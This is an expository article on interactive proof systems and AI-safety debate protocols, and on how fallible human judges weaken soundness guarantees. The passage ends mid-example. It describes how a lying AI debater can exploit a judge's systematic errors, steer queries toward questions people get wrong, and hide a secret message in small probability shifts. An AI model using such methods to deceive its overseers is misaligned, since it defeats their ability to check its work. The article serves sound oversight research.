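# Fallible and persuadable human judges versus the sound verifier of proof systems

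## What proof systems assume about the verifier, and where the human judge enters

In computational complexity theory, a proof system is a set of rules that lets a weak party, the *verifier*, check the claims of a powerful but untrusted party, the *prover*. In 1985 Babai, and separately Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, added interaction, which lets the verifier ask questions, toss coins, and ask further questions that depend on the answers. Some of the best-known theorems that came out of this work show that a verifier with modest resources can check computations it could never run itself.

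Since 2018, AI safety researchers have applied the theory of proof systems to what they call scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for them to check directly. The AI system acts as the prover, and a person, or a model standing in for one, acts as the verifier and is called the *judge*. The theorems are attractive here because they hold against any prover, however clever or dishonest. But their proofs assume that the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check correctly, and people misread things, get tired, hold wrong beliefs and fall for bad arguments. How much of the theory still applies to a human judge depends on the kinds of mistakes the judge makes and on which role in the theorem the human fills.

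### Certificates and coins

Suppose a prover claims that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution and hands over a completed grid as proof. The grid is a *certificate*, a single message offered as proof of a claim. The verifier checks that the grid keeps the printed clues and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one is quick. If the puzzle has a solution, a prover who knows it can always get the verifier to accept. If it has none, the verifier rejects every possible grid, because each one fails at least one of these checks.

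*Completeness* means that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability when the prover is honest. *Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a small probability, whatever the prover sends. The *soundness error* is the highest probability with which any prover can make the verifier accept a false claim.

A verifier that checks certificates never accepts a false claim, although verifiers in proof systems are commonly said to accept false claims "only rarely". The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that a fast algorithm can check. *Short Quantum Games* (Gutoski, 2005) defines NP so that the verifier must reject a false claim whatever certificate comes with it, which makes the soundness error exactly zero. The small error arises in interactive proofs, where the verifier tosses coins and some outcomes can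 lead it to accept a false claim.

A verifier can save time by checking only part of a Sudoku solution. The prover fixes the grid, and the verifier confirms the clues and then checks one of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, chosen at random. An invalid grid has an error in at least one of them, so the verifier catches it with probability at least 1/27, and the soundness error is at most 26/27. That bound is weak, but a hundred independent picks reduce it to about 2.3%. The bound holds only if the prover fixes the grid before seeing the pick. Otherwise the prover could make the chosen row, column or box valid and put the errors elsewhere.

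Written out, the soundness condition for an interactive proof is that for every false claim $x$ and every prover $P^*$,

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after talking to } P^*] \le s,$$

where the probability is over the verifier's own coins. "Every prover" stands outside the probability. So the zero-error certificate and the small-error interactive proof have the important thing in common: the bound covers every message that a prover could send, and whatever chance remains comes from coins that the prover cannot control.

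Soundness is a much stronger property than accuracy. If a judge is right about 95% of the arguments in a test set, the 5% error rate is an average over the arguments the testers collected, and a prover can use others. A soundness error of 5% means that the verifier has at most a 5% chance of accepting even the most persuasive false argument. People can rely on this bound without knowing the prover's aims or abilities, and they expect to know little about either in a strong AI system.

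### The debate game and its stand-in for the human

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) linked proof systems to AI oversight in *AI safety via debate*. In their basic game, two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that there is an expedited service. The judge follows one line of argument through what may be an enormous tree of possible ones. The hope is that two strong opponents will steer towards the branch that settles the question.

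To say something precise about the game, Irving and colleagues take the human out. They put in an arbitrary algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. $H$ reads a statement and outputs one bit, true or false. The agents may have unlimited computing power. What such a judge can settle then depends on what it gets to read:

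| What $H$ reads | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The question | $H(q)$ | P |
| The question and one certificate | $\exists x.\ H(q,x)$ | NP |
| A statement and one reply | $\exists x\, \forall y.\ H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| A debate of polynomial length | $\exists x_0 \forall x_1 \exists x_2 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

Here $\exists x$ means that Alice can find some message, and $\forall y$ means that her message must succeed whatever Bob replies. P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve unaided, which corresponds to a judge who answers the question directly. NP corresponds to a judge who cannot find the answer but can recognise a good one. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time, such as working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

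Counting primes shows how a short debate can settle a question that would take the judge far too long to answer alone. Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16 (there are six). She must split the claim, so she says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first is true, so Bob challenges the second. Alice splits again, claiming one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the range from 13 to 16. Alice then claims one prime in 13 to 14 and one in 15 to 16. Bob challenges the second range, and Alice must say that 15 is prime. The judge has checked a few additions and now checks one number. For a range up to $2^{100}$, the same game takes a hundred splits, whereas counting directly would mean checking $2^{100}$ numbers. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning challenge.

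The mathematics is older than its use in AI safety. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, traces the equivalence between polynomial-time debates and PSPACE to Chandra and Stockmeyer in the 1970s. In this framework, a single-certificate NP proof is a one-turn debate. Shamir later proved that interactive proofs also reach all of PSPACE (IP = PSPACE), and Drucker describes Shamir's protocol as a debate whose second player plays only random strings. The verifier accepts true claims with certainty and false ones with probability at most 1/2.

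Debate changes what soundness means. In an interactive proof, the verifier uses its own randomness to guard against a lying prover, whereas in a debate it relies on the other debater. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, require that if the claim is false, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the protocol honestly, whatever his opponent Alice does. The guarantee still covers every message the liar could send, but it now depends on a competent opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that this requires two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Irving and colleagues' central claim, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, has the same dependence. They say that whether the claim is true in any given setting is an empirical matter.

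Irving and colleagues' theorem also depends on fitting the judge to the task. They prove that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play solves the problem. For counting primes, the judge is a program that adds and tests for primality, and for Go it is the rules of Go. Human judges can't be chosen in this way, because people come with the judgement they have, including belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only", and they write that above some threshold of judge performance, the debaters' capacity is practically the only limit. For them, the open question is whether humans are above that threshold.

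### Cross-examination

Debaters in the basic game can exploit vagueness. For example, Alice might claim that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four), with three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". She then counts 5 in whichever half Bob challenges. Each half is defensible on its own, and she doesn't have to decide what "between" means until Bob has chosen.

Cross-examination takes that freedom away. Bob asks a separate copy of Alice, taken from before the split, "does 'between 5 and 10' include 5?" This copy cannot know which half Bob challenged and cannot coordinate with the Alice who is still arguing. If the copies answer consistently, one of the two halves is now false and Bob attacks it. If they don't, Bob shows the judge the contradiction. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) credit the idea to Barnes and Christiano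 and note that it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class defined like NP except that the certificates may be exponentially long. Roughly, the copies let the judge consult individual entries of a certificate far too long to read in full, while preventing a lying Alice from changing it between questions.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) also uses "cross-examination" for a different game, in which Alice writes down every intermediate step of a computation and Bob points to one wrong step. The verifier reads Bob's pointer and looks only at that step. For a Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) with a billion gates, this means reading about 33 bits. In what follows, "cross-examination" means questioning copies.

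*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a related technique that needs no second debater. The prover is a model whose execution the verifier controls, so the verifier can rewind it to an earlier point and ask something else. Both techniques restrict the prover but don't make the judge any better at telling a good answer from a bad one.

### The human as verifier and the human as oracle

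Shamir's protocol reaches PSPACE with a single prover, but it needs a full mathematical description of the computation under dispute. Nobody has such a description of a person's judgement, which is the reason to add a second prover. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts a long legal contract. Humans have to judge whether each passage is right, but paying experts to read every passage of every draft would cost far too much.

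They model human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box $\mathcal{O}$ that takes a question and returns an answer. A machine $M$ represents the instructions, such as "ask about each passage, and approve the contract if every passage is fine". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) likewise treats $M$ as a plan in natural language and each query as a question for a person. Running $M$ in full would take a huge number of human answers, so the verifier needs a protocol that gets the same result from a few.

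The theorem that PSPACE problems have debates still holds when computations can call a black box, or oracle, but IP = PSPACE does not. Results that still hold in this setting are said to *relativize*, and Chen and colleagues quote researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as saying that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Chen and colleagues also give the intuition for one failure to relativize. If the final answer depends on every oracle answer being right, a verifier facing one prover would have to check them all. With an honest opponent to point out a wrong answer, the verifier only has to check that one.

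The theorem's guarantee is limited because correctness is, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it, "defined by human judgement". In the oracle model, the true claims are the inputs $x$ for which $M^{\mathcal{O}}(x) = 1$, where $M^{\mathcal{O}}$ is the machine running on the human's answers. If every reader in the pool thinks a defective clause is fine, then the contract containing it is a true claim under the theorem, and the honest debater is the one who correctly predicts that people will approve the clause. Even with zero soundness error, the protocol accepts the defective contract.

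A theorem of this kind can hold even when the human is wrong. It guarantees that an efficient protocol gives the same verdict as a very long consultation with the human. Concluding that the outcome is good requires a further premise, that the result of running $M$ on the human's answers is safe. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* states this premise separately. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as a black-box oracle, so those theorems all need some such premise from elsewhere.

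Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead make the human the verifier, who may carry out a check wrongly. In their model, the truth of a claim is a fixed fact that neither party can look up. Their running example is a conference schedule that an AI system says is free of clashes. The organiser writes out the full list of $J$ requirements, picks one at random and compares the relevant entries with the records. If the schedule has a clash, a correctly executed check exposes it with probability at least $1/J$, whatever the AI system says. But the organiser may misread the entries, and the guarantee has to allow for that.

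Suppose a speaker has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, and the organiser looks at the times and decides they don't overlap. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an error that raises the probability of accepting a bad schedule and worsens the bound by an amount one can calculate. In the oracle model, "do these sessions overlap?" would be a question for $\mathcal{O}$, the answer "no" would be correct by definition, and no quantity in the theorem would change.

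Treating the human as the verifier makes human errors visible but weakens the guarantees. In one example, Zhang and colleagues have a person verify a matrix product by multiplying the matrices out, an exact check that would have zero soundness error if an algorithm performed it. They assume, rather than measure, that the person does this correctly with probability 0.938. The guaranteed bound on false acceptance is then about 6.2%, above their 5% target.

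Real oversight schemes tend to put the human in both positions. A rater who reads the last claim of a debate supplies an oracle answer ("this passage is fine") and also carries out a step of the protocol (reading the right passage and applying the rule about who wins). Reading the wrong passage or misapplying the rule is a failure to run the protocol, but misjudging the passage is not a failure under the theorem.

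### Random, systematic and argument-induced error

Judges make different kinds of errors, and the kind matters more for the guarantees than the overall error rate. Let $p(q, m)$ be the probability that the judge answers question $q$ wrongly after reading the prover's message $m$. In classical theory, the verifier has $p(q, m) = 0$ for every question and message.

A *random error* is a mistake that the judge makes with some probability $p$ each time the question is asked. An organiser who misreads a timetable today may well read it correctly tomorrow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include this case in their 2023 model by making each oracle response an independent random draw. If $p$ is below one half and the draws are independent, asking several times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error.

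A *systematic error* is a wrong answer that the judge gives every time to a particular question, so $p = 1$ for that question and repeating it doesn't help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that the biases of human evaluators can lead to such errors in oversight. According to UK AISI, a protocol can overcome noise by sampling enough, but it has to use different questions to get around a systematic error.

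An *argument-induced error* is a mistake that the prover's choice of message causes or makes more likely. Here $p$ depends on $m$, and soundness depends on the maximum of $p$ over all messages the prover could send. A judge might do very well on ordinary arguments and still have a maximum close to 1. Such errors can arise without anyone intending them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when training optimises AI agents for the approval of human reviewers, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those the reviewers are least likely to catch.

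A small experiment in the original debate paper shows the same pattern, with a neural network as the judge. The network had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors were spread fairly widely across the digits. Irving and colleagues then had an honest player and a liar, each committed to a label in advance, take turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, but the lies that still succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 4 as a 9. The network was the same in both tests, but in the second the liar was choosing pixels to exploit its weaknesses.

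Systematic and argument-induced error can overlap, because a debater who cannot change the judge's mind can still influence which questions the judge gets. UK AISI points out that debaters might concentrate their queries on questions that people rarely meet and mostly get wrong. A judge with fixed wrong beliefs about one question in a thousand could then be wrong in most of the debates that matter.

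## Theory: judges who make random mistakes

Independent random error is the easiest kind to correct, because a judge who gets a question wrong once will probably get it right on another try. Correcting it requires extra human answers, and the number depends on what they are used for. Settling one yes-or-no question may take a dozen, while the main theorem about debates with noisy judges, with its constants as printed, requires about 20 million.

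### Majority voting

Take a judge who gets a yes-or-no question wrong 30% of the time, with a fresh chance of error at each asking. Someone puts the question eleven times, or puts it once to each of eleven such judges, and goes with the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least six of the eleven votes are wrong, and the probability of that is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.3)^k(0.7)^{11-k}\approx 0.078.$$

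Eleven votes therefore cut the error rate from 30% to 7.8%. For the general case there is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent draws strays from its expected value. With $n$ independent votes and an error rate $p$ below one half, it gives

$$\Pr[\text{majority wrong}] \le e^{-2n(1/2-p)^2}.$$

The error shrinks exponentially as votes are added, so 173 votes bring this judge's error below one in a million. A judge who is wrong 49% of the time needs about 69,000 votes to reach the same bound, because the exponent contains the square of the margin between $p$ and one half. Complexity theorists call this *amplification by repetition*, and they use it so routinely that in many theorems they prove only a modest gap between the probabilities of accepting true and false claims, then rely on repetition to widen it.

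Amplification fails when the judges share their errors. If 10% of the items fool every judge, and the judges err independently 22.2% of the time on the other items, a single vote is still wrong 30% of the time overall. Looking at single votes therefore can't distinguish this panel from the first one.

| Votes | Majority wrong, all errors independent | Majority wrong, 10% of items fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
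| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.4% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 10.2% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 10.0% |

With three votes, the two panels have similar error rates. By 21 votes, the second panel's error rate is close to 10%, and adding more votes will never take it below that. The judges agree perfectly on the items that fool everyone, so anyone who used agreement between judges as a sign of quality would rate those items among the most reliable. Where real panels fall between these two columns has to be measured.

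### Computations that need many noisy answers

Overseers usually need more than one answer. If a judge reads each of a contract's thousand passages once and is wrong 30% of the time, about 300 of the answers will be wrong.

Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, worked out how many questions an algorithm needs to ask when it computes with such answers. In their model, the algorithm asks one question at a time and can base each question on earlier answers. Each answer is correct with probability at least $p$, a constant above one half, and the errors are independent. The final output may be wrong with probability at most $Q$.

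The simple fix is to repeat every question and take the majority answer. If the algorithm would ask a perfect judge $d$ questions, it asks each one on the order of $\log(d/Q)$ times. Each majority answer is then wrong with probability at most $Q/d$, so the chance that any of the $d$ answers is wrong is at most $Q$. For the contract, with $Q$ at 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 125 readings per passage, or 125,000 in all.

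Feige and colleagues' main result is that some problems need that logarithmic factor and others don't. With a perfect judge, it takes $N$ answers to find out whether all of $N$ passages are fine, and the same number to find out whether the number of defective ones is even. With a noisy judge, the first question takes on the order of $N\log(1/Q)$ answers and the second $N\log(N/Q)$. So for a fixed error target, as the contract gets longer, the number of answers per passage stays the same for the first question but keeps rising for the second. In the second problem, a mistake about any passage flips the result.

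The saving comes from keeping long series of comparisons for the stages when few candidates are left, as in a sports tournament. Suppose $N$ teams enter, and the better team wins any game with probability at least $p$. The teams pair up and play one game in the first round, the winners play three games in the second, five in the third, and so on. Most teams go out after very few games. A tournament of 1,024 teams takes 3,049 games, about three times the 1,023 that would be enough if the better team always won. The chance that the best team fails to win stays below a fixed multiple of $1-p$ however many teams enter, and longer series at every stage reduce it further. Looking for a defective passage is a similar problem, since it means finding the maximum of a thousand zeros and ones, where a one marks a defect. A sensible reader therefore looks quickly at most passages and rereads only the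 suspicious ones.

These upper bounds also hold if an adversary sets the reliability of each answer separately, anywhere from $p$ upwards, so the judge can be better at some questions than at others. But the judge must be right with probability above one half on every question. The bounds therefore don't cover a judge who always gets a particular question wrong, or one whom an arguer can persuade to answer a question wrongly most of the time.

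Debate can further reduce the number of votes needed, because fewer answers have to be right. In the version where Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one wrong step, the judge only has to answer a question about that step. Eleven votes on that question reduce the judge's error to 7.8%, however long the computation is.

### A debate about probabilities

The calculations so far treat a noisy answer as an unreliable reading of a fixed truth. In the part of their 2023 paper that deals with random answers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead treat the probability that a person would say yes as the fact the debaters argue about.

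In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and writes a plan for a meta-analysis. The plan is to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. People will disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. Alice might claim that three out of four people would say a certain study has one. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the fraction who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

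In the formal version, the plan is a machine $M$ that takes $T$ steps and queries the human-judgement oracle $\mathcal{O}$. Alice claims that $M$ outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this. They go through the steps in order.

1. Alice states a probability $\hat p_t$ that the next bit of the computation is 1, given the earlier bits that it depends on.
2. The debaters draw a random number together. Each asks a separate copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two and drops the whole part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
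3. If the result is at most $\hat p_t$, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob can abort if he thinks that Alice's stated probability is wrong. The verifier then puts the disputed question to humans many times and compares the fraction of yes-answers with $\hat p_t$. Alice loses if the two differ by too much and wins if they don't.
5. If Bob never aborts, the verifier accepts or rejects according to the last bit.

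The joint draw prevents either debater from steering the computation. If one of the two numbers is uniformly random and independent of the other, the fractional part of their sum is also uniformly random. Alice can still lie about the probabilities, but Bob can abort if she does.

Small lies are harder to deal with. If Alice shades every probability by about $1/T$, no single step looks wrong, yet over $T$ steps the shading can add up to a large change in the final result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict the theorem to plans that don't react too strongly to small shifts in human opinion. A machine $M$ is *K-Lipschitz* at the oracle $\mathcal{O}$ if, for every other oracle $\mathcal{O}'$,

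$$\sup_x\Big|\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\Big| < K\,\sup_z\Big|\Pr[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\Big|.$$

The right side is the largest shift in the answer to any question $z$, and the left side is the largest resulting shift in the output on any input $x$. For a plan that picks one study at random and reports what one person thinks of it, $K$ is about 1. For a plan that approves a contract only if readers approve each of a thousand passages, $K$ is about 1,000. A good contract is certain to pass if readers always approve good passages, but if they approve them 99.9% of the time, it passes with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Any machine that runs for $T$ steps meets the condition with some $K$ of order $T$, so the condition is only restrictive when $K$ is much smaller than that.

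The main result, Theorem 6.2, is that if a $K$-Lipschitz machine decides a problem, this protocol decides it with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The verifier asks the human judge $O(K^2)$ questions, a number that doesn't depend on the length of the computation. An honest debater needs $O(K^2T\log T)$ time, and the guarantee holds even if a dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

The proof sets a tolerance of $1/d$, where $d = \lceil 150K\rceil$. If all of Alice's stated probabilities are within $1/d$ of the truth, the debate is a faithful run of $M$ with a slightly different population of humans, and the Lipschitz condition ensures that the probability of $M$ outputting 1 changes by less than $K/d \le 1/150$. If one of her probabilities is further off, an honest Bob will almost certainly notice and abort, and the verifier's sample will almost certainly confirm the error. For a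 false claim, $M$ outputs 1 with probability below 1/3. Adding 1/150 for the tolerance and 1/25 and 1/50 for unlucky samples gives an upper bound of 2/5.

The computer-checked version, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, uses the proof language Lean to confirm that the protocol is correct. It assumes a slightly weaker Lipschitz condition, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. It covers the number of oracle queries but not the other computational resources the protocol uses.

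### What the noisy debate costs

When Bob aborts, the verifier takes $192\,d^2\log 100$ samples of human judgement. For $K=1$, the smallest value of practical interest, $d$ is 150 and the number of samples is

$$192 \cdot 150^2 \cdot \ln 100 \approx 19.9\text{ million}.$$

All of these must be independent answers to the same question. For $K=10$ the number is about two billion. These figures come from the protocol as printed in the paper, which recommends trusting the constants in the Lean version, which differ, in case of doubt. Loose bounds in the proof explain only part of these large numbers. For $K=1$ the verifier checks whether Alice's figure is within 1/600, a sixth of a percentage point, of the sample's. An honest Alice's estimate may be off by half that margin, so the sample has to be accurate to within 1/1,200. By a normal approximation, even a sample no larger than necessary would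 need up to about two million answers to be that precise with 98% confidence.

When a question has a clear answer, a few dozen samples are enough to overcome a judge's noise. At a 30% error rate, the share of yes-votes will be near either 30% or 70%, and those are easy to distinguish. The protocol needs millions of samples because it has to distinguish 75% from 75.2%. Its tolerance shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, which gives the $K^2$ in the theorem.

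Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem's debate saves human effort only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Carrying out the plan once, without any debate, takes at most $T$ human answers and gives the right result with probability above 2/3, compared with the 3/5 that the debate guarantees. Because of the constants in the theorem, a debate with $K=1$ saves effort only for plans that would consult people more than about 20 million times. Raising 3/5 to 95% by majority vote takes about 70 debates, any of which may end in an abort.

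Under the theorem, whoever writes the plan must also correct for ordinary mistakes, because $M$ has to reach the right result two times out of three on the noisy answers that people actually give. If readers misjudge 30% of passages, a plan that relies on one reading of each of a thousand passages will reject practically every good contract, and a debate about that plan will confirm the rejection. The plan itself has to include repeat readings. With 125 per passage, the plan works and is also much less sensitive, since a small shift in opinion rarely overturns a large majority. A normal approximation puts its $K$ at about 12, down from about 1,000. Even so, the verifier in a disputed debate would need nearly three billion answers, while carrying out the plan directly takes 125,000.

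So the theorem matters mostly for extremely long computations, where it shows that random disagreement among humans doesn't by itself stop a debate from working. Later protocols keep some limit on sensitivity. In the newest one, by Li and colleagues, Bob can win outright by showing that Alice's argument would fail if a few of its sub-claims were wrong.

The tolerance for noise gives Alice some freedom too. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, let her shift every stated probability up or down by a tiny amount, depending on a secret she wants to convey. In their example, she debates whether a bridge is unsafe and tilts her evidence to suggest that poor maintenance is to blame. If the shift is under $1/(16d)$, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the honest computation gives. The verdict stays sound, but people who read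 the transcript can also pick up what she wanted to convey. The amount of information the transcript carries about her secret grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift. For $K=1$ the largest such shift is 1/2,400, so the leak becomes substantial only after some millions of steps. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge a steady drift over many rounds, which makes smaller biases detectable but gives the verifier more work.

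Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the theorem deals only partly with fallible judgement. They leave open whether debate can work when the oracle gives wrong answers on a limited set of questions, either arbitrary or random. They point out that the oracle is likely to be flawed in practice, because developers usually train a model to imitate human judgement from a limited number of examples. Asking such a model the same question again may reproduce its mistake. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human answers very accurately, and it is an open question whether approximate predictions would be enough.

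### When the human may botch the check

In all of these debates, the verifier compares numbers and applies the rules perfectly. Zhang and colleagues instead let the human reviewer make mistakes, as the organiser does when misreading the conference schedule.

Two numbers describe a check. If the reviewer carries it out correctly, a false claim passes with probability at most $q$. The reviewer carries it out correctly with probability at least $c$. A false claim certainly fails when the reviewer makes no mistake and the check exposes the falsehood, and the probability of that is at least $c(1-q)$. Therefore

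$$\Pr[\text{a false claim passes}] \le \bar q = 1-c(1-q).$$

The bound assumes the worst case, in which a botched check always lets a false claim through. If a correctly performed check catches a false claim one time in ten and the reviewer is 99% reliable, then $\bar q = 1 - 0.99 \cdot 0.1 = 0.901$.

One pass is weak evidence, so the reviewer keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each pass multiplies the score by $1/\bar q$, and the reviewer rejects the claim at the first failed check. The reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. For $\delta = 5\%$, the score must reach 20.

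To see why this works, think of the score as a gambler's money. When the claim is false, each round multiplies the money by $1/\bar q$ with probability at most $\bar q$ and otherwise wipes it out, so on average the gambler never gains. Someone who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £20. This fact is known as Ville's inequality, and it gives Zhang and colleagues' first theorem. If the claim is false, then for every strategy of the prover,

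$$\Pr[\text{the reviewer ever accepts}] \le \delta.$$

The rounds needn't be independent. The prover can adapt to everything that has happened, and the reviewer can choose questions based on earlier answers, as long as the two bounds hold in every round.

The second theorem covers true claims. Even an honest AI system sometimes gives an inadequate answer, for example by citing the wrong record. Let $a_m$ be the least probability that its answer in round $m$ is adequate and $c_m$ the least probability that the reviewer then checks it correctly. If $R$ passes are enough to reach the threshold and fit within the reviewer's budget, then

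$$\Pr[\text{the reviewer accepts a true claim}] \ge \prod_{m=1}^{R} a_m c_m.$$

The product shrinks with every round because each round is another chance for something to go wrong. The table shows the effect on the check that catches a false claim one time in ten, with $\delta = 5\%$ and an AI system whose answers are always adequate.

| Reliability of the reviewer, $c$ | Passes needed | Guaranteed acceptance of a true claim |
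|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 29 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 31 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 32 | 3% |

A reviewer who gets one check in ten wrong needs 32 checks to keep the chance of accepting a false claim at or below 5%, only three more than a perfect reviewer needs. Preserving soundness therefore takes little extra work, but completeness drops sharply, because the reviewer accepts a true claim only after getting all 32 checks right. For a true claim to have a 90% chance of acceptance, the reviewer could get no more than about one check in 275 wrong.

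### How much depends on rejecting at the first failure

The 3% is a worst-case guarantee, not a forecast. It assumes that every mistake in checking a true claim leads to rejection, just as the soundness bound assumes that every mistake in checking a false claim leads to acceptance. A reviewer whose mistakes usually don't cause true claims to be rejected would accept many more of them.

The stopping rule is also strict. A reviewer with 99% reliability could instead make 47 checks and accept if at most one fails. The chance of accepting a false claim would still be at most 5%, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true one would rise from 75% to about 92%. With 62 checks and two permitted failures, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim would be over 97%.

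Tolerating some failed checks does not help the reviewer with 90% reliability. A true claim is guaranteed to pass only 90% of the checks, and a false one might pass 91%, so these bounds are not enough to distinguish them, however long the review is. Tolerating failures is useful only if $c > 1-c(1-q)$, which for this check means a reliability above about 0.909. Repeating the whole review fails for a similar reason, since the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim (3%) is lower than the permitted chance of accepting a false one (5%).

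This reviewer could do better if mistakes were independent from one round to the next. Zhang and colleagues don't assume this, which makes their theorems more general but their guarantees weaker. With independent mistakes, the reviewer can carry out each check five times and take the majority result, which raises the reliability of a check from 0.9 to 0.991. The review then needs 29 passes, or 145 separate readings, and a true claim has at least a 78% chance of acceptance. Repetition doesn't help a reviewer who misreads the same timetable entry in the same way every time.

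### Small checks or one large one

Under these bounds, several small checks can succeed where one complete check fails. In Zhang and colleagues' matrix example, a person who checks whether $AB = C$ for 20-by-20 matrices by multiplying out $AB$ misses the 5% target for false acceptance. In an easier test, due to Freivalds, the person picks a random column $t$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Bt)$ with $Ct$. If $C$ is wrong, the two differ with probability at least one half. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes much less work than multiplying two matrices, and Zhang and colleagues assume that a person can do it with a reliability of about 0.99.

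Five such tests lower the bound on false acceptance to 3.3% and guarantee that a true claim is accepted at least 91% of the time, which meets the targets of 5% and 90%. With four tests, the chance of accepting a false claim is too high, and with six, the acceptance rate for true claims falls below 90%. The paper's general result, Proposition 3, compares the two designs under the same total effort. Splitting the work leaves less effort for each small check and adds chances for error, so it helps only if each small check is enough easier than the large one to make up for both.

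How much easier small checks are for real people is an open question. The reliabilities in the example come from an assumed formula in which a check gets less reliable as the person has to keep more in mind. If the assumed mental load of multiplying out the matrices were halved, the single large check would also meet both targets.

Small checks also have to catch errors reasonably often. A schedule of ten sessions gives the organiser a list of 100 requirements, and the guaranteed probability that a randomly chosen one exposes a clash is only 1/100. With a reliability of 0.9 and $\delta = 5\%$, the organiser needs 332 passes in a row. An organiser who spends four fifths of the questions on hunches and one fifth on random picks needs 1,663, because hunches don't count towards the theorem's guarantee. In both cases the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is practically zero. With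 a budget of 20 rounds, the organiser can never accept any schedule, so the procedure is sound but useless. Going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker, and a reviewer who made no mistakes would then know whether the schedule had a clash.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model defended answers and another questioned it, but did no tests on people. On a set of hard science questions, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 accepted without change 7 of 47 wrong initial answers and 101 of 151 right ones. On a harder exam, it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The questioning model did not follow the prescribed checks or the threshold rule, so the results can't be used to estimate $c$.

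That number will be hard to obtain for humans. The theorem requires a lower bound on reliability that holds in every round, whatever happened before and whatever the prover sends. An average over many reviewers and tasks doesn't provide one, since a tired reviewer may fall below that average late in a session. A prover can also answer every question truthfully but arrange the records so that they are easy to misread.

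## Theory: judges who are consistently wrong on some questions

The number 91 looks prime but is 7 × 13. Suppose a judge firmly believes it is prime and is right about every other number up to 100. There are 25 primes in that range, but Alice claims there are 26. She plays the halving game with Bob, who challenges one half of the range at a time. At each split she puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91.

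| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 25 | 26 |
| 51 to 100 | 10 | 11 |
| 76 to 100 | 4 | 5 |
| 89 to 100 | 2 | 3 |
| 89 to 94 | 1 | 2 |
| 89 to 91 | 1 | 2 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 |

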